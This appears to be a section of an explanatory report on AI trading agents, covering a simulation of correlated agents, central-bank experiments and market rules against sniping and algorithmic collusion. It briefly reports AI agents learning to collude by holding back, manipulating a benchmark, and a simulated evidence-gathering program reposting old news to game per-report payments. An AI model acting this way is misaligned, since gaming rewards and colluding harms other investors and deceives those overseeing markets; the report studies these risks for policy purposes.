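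Each simulated client has an agent that forms a view of 20 large US shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades. Half the agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises above a target. Three in ten halve their holdings after a loss of 15%. Clients talk to their agents more often after large price moves, which leads to more trading. The underlying returns come from real daily prices from 1990 to 2022, and the agents' orders move prices roughly in proportion to the square root of their size. Kohli's main measure, referred to below as "the worst fall", is the five-day drop in the share index caused by the agents' own orders that is exceeded in only 1% of periods.

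#### Why millions of clients behave like two

The agents run on a few language models. One company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Kohli measures concentration by H, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares, which comes to 0.66. The number of independent investors to which the agents' views are equivalent, however many clients they serve, is

1 / [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × H)]

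Here h is the part of each view that reflects the client's own circumstances, and ρ is the part of the models' opinions that they all share. Kohli sets h at 0.4 and ρ at 0.48, which gives a result of 2.0. Even if the clients were spread over very many small companies, so that H was close to zero, the result would rise only to 3.5, because the models would still share many opinions.

#### What concentration does and does not worsen

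In the simulation, the worst market fall depended mainly on how much of the market the agents managed. It rose from 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Increasing concentration from fully independent views to a single provider changed the worst fall little and, if anything, reduced it.

An agent that likes one company's shares usually buys them and sells another's, which has little effect on the whole index. The index falls when agents move out of shares altogether, which the automated risk rules make them do. The worst fall for agents that acted immediately was about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as for automated advisers that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month. These ratios come from only three runs at each level, so they are quite uncertain.

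Concentration made a faulty provider more dangerous. Kohli gave agents a falsely pessimistic view for five days and measured how far the index fell. It fell by 1.05% when the error affected a provider serving 80% of agents, by 0.67% when the provider served 40%, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. Having ten providers gave no protection when they all made the same error.

Kohli also concludes that shared views cause crowding in individual shares, though the evidence for this is weaker. Agents with stronger opinions pushed individual shares further from their normal prices, but dividing the agents among ten equal providers reduced these movements by at most about 5%. Giving more weight to each client's circumstances reduced them by 10% to 15%.

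#### Which remedies worked

Kohli tested each remedy on a market where agents managed 5% of the shares. The last column of the table shows the change in clients' yearly return after an allowance for risk:

| Remedy | Change in the worst fall | Change for clients, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Random variation added to every agent's views (strongest version) | +12% | −2.26 |
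| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Limiting the agents' combined trading on busy days | −35% | No measurable change |
| Giving agents different risk limits | −52% | No measurable change |
| Spread trades, combined limit and different risk limits | −63% | +0.36 |

The successful remedies all change when and how much agents sell, without changing their opinions. Giving agents different risk limits worked best against volatility targets, because the agents no longer all reacted to the same rise in volatility. Spreading trades out worked best against the rule that halves holdings after a loss, because it made those large sales less abrupt.

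Kohli also added the agents to replays of past crises. With 10% of the market, they deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points and the 1998 fall by 2.5. They made the 2008 trough slightly shallower because they sold early in that long decline and began buying again before the lowest point. The three remedies together reduced the extra fall in 2020 from 8.6 points to about 2.5, but the uncertainty in the reduced figure is just as large.

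A supervisor would struggle to see the danger in ordinary statistics. The index's yearly volatility was 19.5% without the agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. Kohli therefore proposes a fragility index, calculated from the agents' combined orders, market volatility and the effect of orders on prices. Across 240 simulated markets with different settings, the fragility index explained 56% of the variation in later worst falls, while the concentration of providers explained none. Each wealth platform would only have to report a total, so a supervisor could calculate the fragility index without seeing any client's trades.

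The simulation may exaggerate market falls because it has no arbitrageurs to buy when the agents sell too much. Its agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, although Kohli based the similarity of their views on measurements of real models. The finding that concentration slightly reduces market falls depends partly on the square-root rule, since the effect almost disappeared when price impact was proportional to order size. The more useful conclusion, that varied risk rules matter more than varied models, was more robust. The combination of remedies reduced the worst fall by at least 59% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions.

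Competition could still prevent firms from adopting the remedies. Kohli applied each one to all the agents at once. Suppose one platform spreads its sales over five days while its rivals sell immediately and push the price from $10.00 to $9.50. That platform may have to sell most of its shares at the lower price, and clients who compare platforms may leave. Different risk limits are easier for one firm to adopt, but a firm can't make its limits differ from its rivals' without knowing theirs. A rule that applied to every platform would avoid both problems, as it does for the fund that earns 7%.

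### What central banks are testing

The Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank have started a joint experiment, *Project Logos* (2026). It builds a simulated market in which some portfolio managers follow fixed rules and others are language models. Researchers can give both kinds the same information and limits and compare how they allocate money. They want to find out which conditions make the managers' decisions more alike, and how language models behave under stress.

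This would fill a gap in Kohli's work, where no language model traded. A poster for the BIS's *Project Logos* also lists ways of changing the agents' behaviour as a topic to explore, with a working prototype and a report as planned outputs. As of its last update, on 4 June, the project was still running and the BIS had reported no results.

In April the Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it rejected the committee's description of its approach to AI as "wait and see", and that its tests of trading agents would focus on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank says it expects the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", as firms deploy more advanced AI. In June the Bank's Breeden warned that trading agents could amplify volatility if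 they reacted in unison (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026).

*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall returned to the subject in November, warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Two weeks later, the Bank of England added in its *Financial Stability Report* that common technologies and providers are connecting the financial system more closely. Business Quarter reported that the Financial Policy Committee also said widespread use of agents could make deposits and investments move faster and leave firms and regulators less time to respond. The Committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

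The committee's clearest recent example of crowded trading involves hedge funds and does not depend on AI. In many government bond markets, funds with a lot of borrowed money follow similar strategies. Market intelligence suggested that some of them had been reducing their positions in French government bonds, which helped push up France's borrowing costs. There was little effect on other markets, including UK government bonds.

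## Changing market rules so that profit-seeking does less harm

An agent trained to maximise profit gives up a strategy once it stops making money. Exchanges and regulators can therefore change the agent's behaviour by changing the rules that determine which trades are profitable, without changing its goal, inspecting its reward or proving what its owner intended. A firm that obeys doesn't fall behind its rivals on that exchange, because the rule removes the profit for them too.

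### The race to an old price

Suppose a share is worth $10.00 and a market maker offers to sell it at $10.01. Public news then raises its value to $10.10. The market maker tries to cancel its offer while nine equally fast firms try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the market maker's cancellation arrives first only one time in ten. The other nine times, it sells a $10.10 share for $10.01 and loses 9 cents, for an average loss of 8.1 cents a share. Traders call this sniping, or latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a trader can act on new information.

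The market maker has to recover the loss from its ordinary customers. Suppose four of them each trade one share for every such jump in price, and the market maker quotes h cents away from the share's value. It earns 4h from the customers and loses 0.9 × (10 − h) on average to snipers, so it breaks even when h is about 1.84 cents. But the firm could also stop quoting and join the snipers, which would earn it a tenth of the prize. It will therefore quote only if

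4h − 0.9 × (10 − h) ≥ 0.1 × (10 − h)

which means that h must be at least 2 cents. With any other number of rivals the answer is the same, so more fast firms don't bring a narrower spread.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of exchanges for the race to trade faster. In classic models, a market maker loses to better-informed traders. In their model, everyone sees the news at the same moment, but someone still profits because the exchange has to process one message first. Wellman told The University Record that "winning a race by one microsecond is as good as winning by a minute." Each firm must keep buying faster equipment because the others do.

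Ordinary market data show only the winner of a race, because a failed attempt leaves the order book unchanged. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from autumn 2015, including failed attempts. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had about 537 races a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second, and the average race was worth about £2. But races made up 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them.

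The races cost everyone else 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or 53p on a £10,000 trade. The effective spread was just over three basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would make trading 17% cheaper. They estimate the total at stake in the world's share markets at about $5 billion a year. According to Lime's *So, How Do You Measure the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race?*, their estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how long a race can last.

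These figures come from one exchange eleven years ago, and Budish also helped devise the leading remedy. No newer direct estimate seems to exist. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of futures trading in Chicago, still relies on the London results because public market data don't include the losers.

### Frequent batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose collecting orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and executing them together at one price. A firm ten microseconds faster than its rivals then benefits from its speed only if news arrives in the last ten microseconds, or one ten-thousandth, of the interval.

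Even then, speed alone doesn't win the shares. Suppose the market maker fails to cancel an offer of 100 shares at $10.01, and nine firms each bid for 100. At any price below $10.10, they want 900 shares but only 100 are for sale, so competition pushes the price up to $10.10. The market maker sells at the right price and loses nothing.

Auctions could also make spoofing harder. If the exchange keeps orders secret until each auction, a spoofer can't mislead other traders with an order that is cancelled beforehand, and any order left in the auction may be executed.

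#### Two exchanges and a fast arbitrageur

In a letter to the CFTC, Wah, Barr and colleagues (2013) supported batch auctions with a simulation by two of them, Elaine Wah and Wellman. The simulation has 250 traders, who each arrive once to trade a single share on one of two exchanges. A public feed reports the best prices across both exchanges after a delay. Suppose the feed shows a best bid of 104 and a best offer of 110. A trader offers to sell at 105 on the first exchange, and before the feed updates, another bids 109 on the second. An infinitely fast arbitrageur buys at 105, sells at 109 and makes 4.

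The other traders lost more than the arbitrageur earned, so the total gains from trade fell. With the arbitrageur present, the average wait for a trade shortened by at most about 30 milliseconds, and spreads widened slightly. Part of the loss came from trades happening too soon. A keen buyer may buy from a reluctant seller when a more willing one would have arrived a moment later.

Wah and Wellman found that a single market with batch auctions produced clearly larger gains when auctions ran every 0.1 to 0.9 seconds. They had deliberately made such gains harder to achieve by assuming that a trade loses 45% of its value for each second of waiting. Most of the improvement seemed to come from pooling orders, and less from stopping the arbitrageur.

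These results may not hold when traders adapt, as real trading agents do. In a later study, *Agent-Based Model Exploration of Latency Arbitrage in Fragmented Financial Markets*, Duffin and Cartlidge (2019) replaced the random bidders with simple learners that adjust their profit margins to recent prices. With these traders, arbitrage helped the divided market, and batch auctions made trading less efficient.

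Wah and Wellman published an expanded model in 2016. Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild it in *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage*, but couldn't match its numbers when the feed had any delay. Many of the model's conclusions also depended on the rule traders use to decide whether to accept a price already on offer. Under another reading of that rule, dividing trade between two exchanges left traders better off in most experiments.

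We therefore can't tell from the simulations whether trading in batches raises the total gains from trade. The case against sniping requires less evidence because it follows from how an exchange orders messages.

#### Auctions in real markets

Aldridge reviews the effects of changes to batch auctions on Taiwan's stock exchange. Between 2010 and 2014, the exchange cut the time between auctions from 25 seconds to 5, which improved the market overall. When it moved to continuous trading in 2020, shares in small and medium-sized companies became more liquid and their prices more accurate, with little change for large companies. Fast traders benefited most from the switch, while individuals who traded smaller companies' shares lost more than before.

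This is evidence against slow auctions, but five seconds is 50 times the interval that Budish, Cramton and Shim suggest. Any interval causes some delay, because no trade can set a new price between auctions.

In Europe, periodic auctions run alongside continuous trading. ESMA found that 99.9% of the orders in these auctions took their prices from other markets, so it would be hard to replace those markets with periodic auctions.

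In *Strategic Market Choice*, Wah, Hurd and Wellman (2015) let simulated fast and slow traders choose between a batch market and a continuous one. Slow traders moved to the batch market to escape the fast ones, and were generally better off there even though the fast traders followed them. Real investors have also shown some preference for auctions. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) cite figures from Euronext Amsterdam, where the continuous order book's share of investors' trading in large companies fell from 65% in 2020 to under 45% in 2025 as trading moved to the closing auction.

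Exchanges have less reason to switch because they sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers beside their own, and both would lose most of their value if microseconds stopped mattering. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) model this in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* and find that competition holds down trading fees but not the profits from selling speed. The inefficient design can therefore persist despite competition.

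### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a delay that an exchange deliberately adds to incoming messages. If the exchange delays only orders that would trade immediately, and not cancellations, the market maker in the example can withdraw its $10.01 offer before any sniper's order reaches the market. Delaying every message equally doesn't change the sequence in which the exchange processes the ten firms' messages.

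The US exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. The delay protects traders whose orders follow the best price on other exchanges, because IEX can update those orders without waiting. It doesn't protect an ordinary order with a fixed price, such as an offer to sell at $10.01.

In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying orders by one to three milliseconds but exempted certain orders from market makers. The economist Sean Foley and co-authors found that fast market makers on Alpha gained, while trading became more expensive across Canada. Market makers could see a large order arrive at other exchanges and withdraw their quotes before it reached Alpha. Better-informed traders may also move to exchanges without a delay and make quoting there riskier, as happens in a model by Brolley and Cimon described in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026).

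Exchanges could also sell the first place in the queue. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) studies such auctions on blockchains, where traders bid for priority instead of spending the money on faster equipment. Sniping can still make money, but whoever runs the auction collects part of the proceeds and could pass it on to market makers.

### Fees on cancelled orders

A firm that loses a race usually has its order cancelled, so a fee on cancellations can make racing less attractive. Suppose the old offer is for 100 shares and is worth $9 to whoever buys them. Each of the ten racers expects to win 90 cents. If the exchange charges $1 for each failed attempt, each also expects to pay 90 cents, and racing earns nothing. But once five firms drop out, each of the remaining five expects to win $1.80 and pay 80 cents, so the fee reduces the number of racers but doesn't end the race.

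Flat fees for cancelling orders fall hardest on honest market makers. A market maker that cancels and replaces its quotes 50 times for each dollar it earns would lose half its income to a fee of one cent per cancellation. A spoofer who cancels two large orders to make $50 would pay two cents. Charging by the size of the cancelled order would cost the spoofer more, but it would also discourage market makers from offering to trade large amounts.

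In April 2012, Canada's market regulator began charging firms for each message. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that message traffic fell by about 30% and spreads rose by about 9%. The fee reduced messaging, but the wider spreads made trading more expensive for other investors.

### Transaction taxes

A tax on each purchase removes strategies that make a very small profit on a lot of trading. In the round trip described earlier, which exploited uneven market impact, the agent bought $9,045 of shares to make $9. A tax of 0.1% would cost $9.05 and turn the profit into a loss. The same tax would barely affect the agent that manipulated a benchmark, because it would owe only $10.50 on the $10,500 of shares it bought to gain $500.

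Sniping also earns little per trade. By a rough calculation from the London figures, races earned about 1.9 basis points on the shares traded in them, so a tax of two basis points would eliminate the average profit. But every other buyer would also pay two basis points, to avoid a cost of about half a basis point. Governments would at least receive the money, whereas firms spend much of their profit from races on getting faster.

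Taxes can also move trading elsewhere. Sweden doubled its tax on share trading in 1986, to 2% for a purchase and sale together, and by 1990 more than half of the trading in Swedish shares had moved to London. France avoided this in 2012 with a 0.2% tax on purchases of large French companies' shares, wherever the purchases took place. Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann found that trading and liquidity fell, with no sign that the market improved in other ways. The tax was also badly suited to stopping snipers, because it applied only to shares that a buyer still held at the end of the day.

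### Duties to keep quoting

The market maker in an earlier example would lose $10,000 by staying in the market during a crash, so it would leave if it sought only profit. If the exchange paid it more than $10,000 to stay, or fined it more than that for leaving, it would stay.

Existing duties are weaker than this. EU rules require firms with market-making algorithms to quote prices for at least half of an exchange's trading hours, but suspend the duty in exceptional circumstances, including extreme volatility. The duty can therefore lapse when other traders most need someone to trade with.

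After the Flash Crash, US regulators required market makers in large companies' shares to keep their quotes within 8% of the best price. This ended the one-cent placeholder bids that had traded during the crash. But a profit-seeking agent that expects losses will still quote as far from the best price as the rule allows, which for a $10.00 share means a bid of $9.20.

A tighter limit would help more, but someone would have to pay the higher cost. Albert Menkveld and Ting Wang found that when small companies on Euronext's Amsterdam market hired market makers to guarantee quotes, their shares became more liquid. Companies may not want to pay enough to guarantee quotes during a crash, since much of the benefit would go to traders in other shares.

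### The market's rules as the agent's reward

In a November paper, Chen and colleagues argue that a market's payoff rule is itself the reward from which trading agents learn. An agent's owner sets profit as the objective, but the exchange's rules determine whether a sniper earns nine cents or nothing from an outdated quote. Researchers who train an agent under fixed market rules therefore leave part of its reward unexamined.

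The researchers tested the idea in a simulated prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a certain event happens, in this case the release of a dataset. A sponsor with a fixed budget paid for liquidity, gathering evidence and checking outcomes. In one design, the trading rule and each of these three functions had a separate target. In the other, the researchers chose all four together to make prices accurate and avoid settling contracts wrongly. The joint design raised the market's score from 2.62 to 4.69, or 79%, and did better in 37 of 40 simulated worlds.

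Nearly all of this gain came from batch auctions. Switching from continuous trading to batch auctions raised the score from 2.53 to 4.69 and turned slow traders' average loss of 3.4 into a profit of 9.2. The 79% therefore depends on the assumption, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, that an exchange pursuing its own target would choose continuous trading. Batch auctions made no difference in markets without slow traders.

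Trading in batches also stopped protecting slow traders when two of Anthropic's Claude models read the news and supplied the agents' forecasts. Batches still improved the overall score in all six worlds tested, but slow traders earned slightly less than under continuous trading. The models' forecasts were more moderate than the scripted agents' forecasts, so the fast agents no longer traded far ahead of the slow ones.

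When the simulated market paid for each report of evidence, the program gathering the evidence reposted old news, and wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world. The researchers attribute this largely to how they built the simulation.

Chen and colleagues start with prediction markets because the contracts have clear outcomes that anyone can use to score the prices. They describe securities markets, with their regulation and systemic risk, as the next setting. A share has no date on which everyone learns what it was worth, so a designer would find it much harder to tell whether a new rule had made its price more accurate.

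### Whether new rules would stop learned collusion

Nobody appears to have tested batch auctions, speed bumps, fees, taxes or quoting duties against agents that have learned to collude in a securities market. According to a European Central Bank review that Chen and colleagues cite, the design of rules for markets of AI agents is largely unstudied.

Most of these rules would probably do little. In Dou and colleagues' simulation, all the orders in each period already execute together at one price, much as in a batch auction, and the agents still learned to hold back. A delay of a few microseconds would not stop agents from punishing a rival in the next period. A cancellation fee would not affect their strategy either, because it doesn't depend on cancelling orders.

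A tax could even add to the harm. In the earlier example, two competing agents each bought 400 shares worth $10.12, and a cartel would have bought 300 each. A tax of three cents a share, less than the UK's 0.5% duty on share purchases, would reduce the competing agents' purchases to 300 each, making the price as inaccurate as under the untaxed cartel. The agents would also have as much reason to collude as before, since by colluding they would buy 225 shares each and still earn an eighth more than by competing.

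Changing what agents can see looks more promising, since Dou and colleagues' agents stopped colluding when they couldn't see the last price. But an exchange can't easily hide a price from the agents that trade at it, and everyone else uses that price too.

Chen and colleagues also cite research in which auction formats and platform rules affected whether algorithms colluded. In the auction study, Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz found that learning algorithms kept their bids low when the winner paid its own bid, but competed when the winner paid the second-highest bid. Telling the algorithms afterwards what bid would have won also made them compete more. This fits Tran and Yu's finding that over-pruning disappears when agents learn what their other possible orders would have earned.

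An exchange could publish all the bids and offers after each auction, which might help agents that hold back from competing by mistake learn to stop. But if agents hold back because they fear punishment, the same data would make it easier to spot a rival that breaks from the collusion, and could strengthen it.
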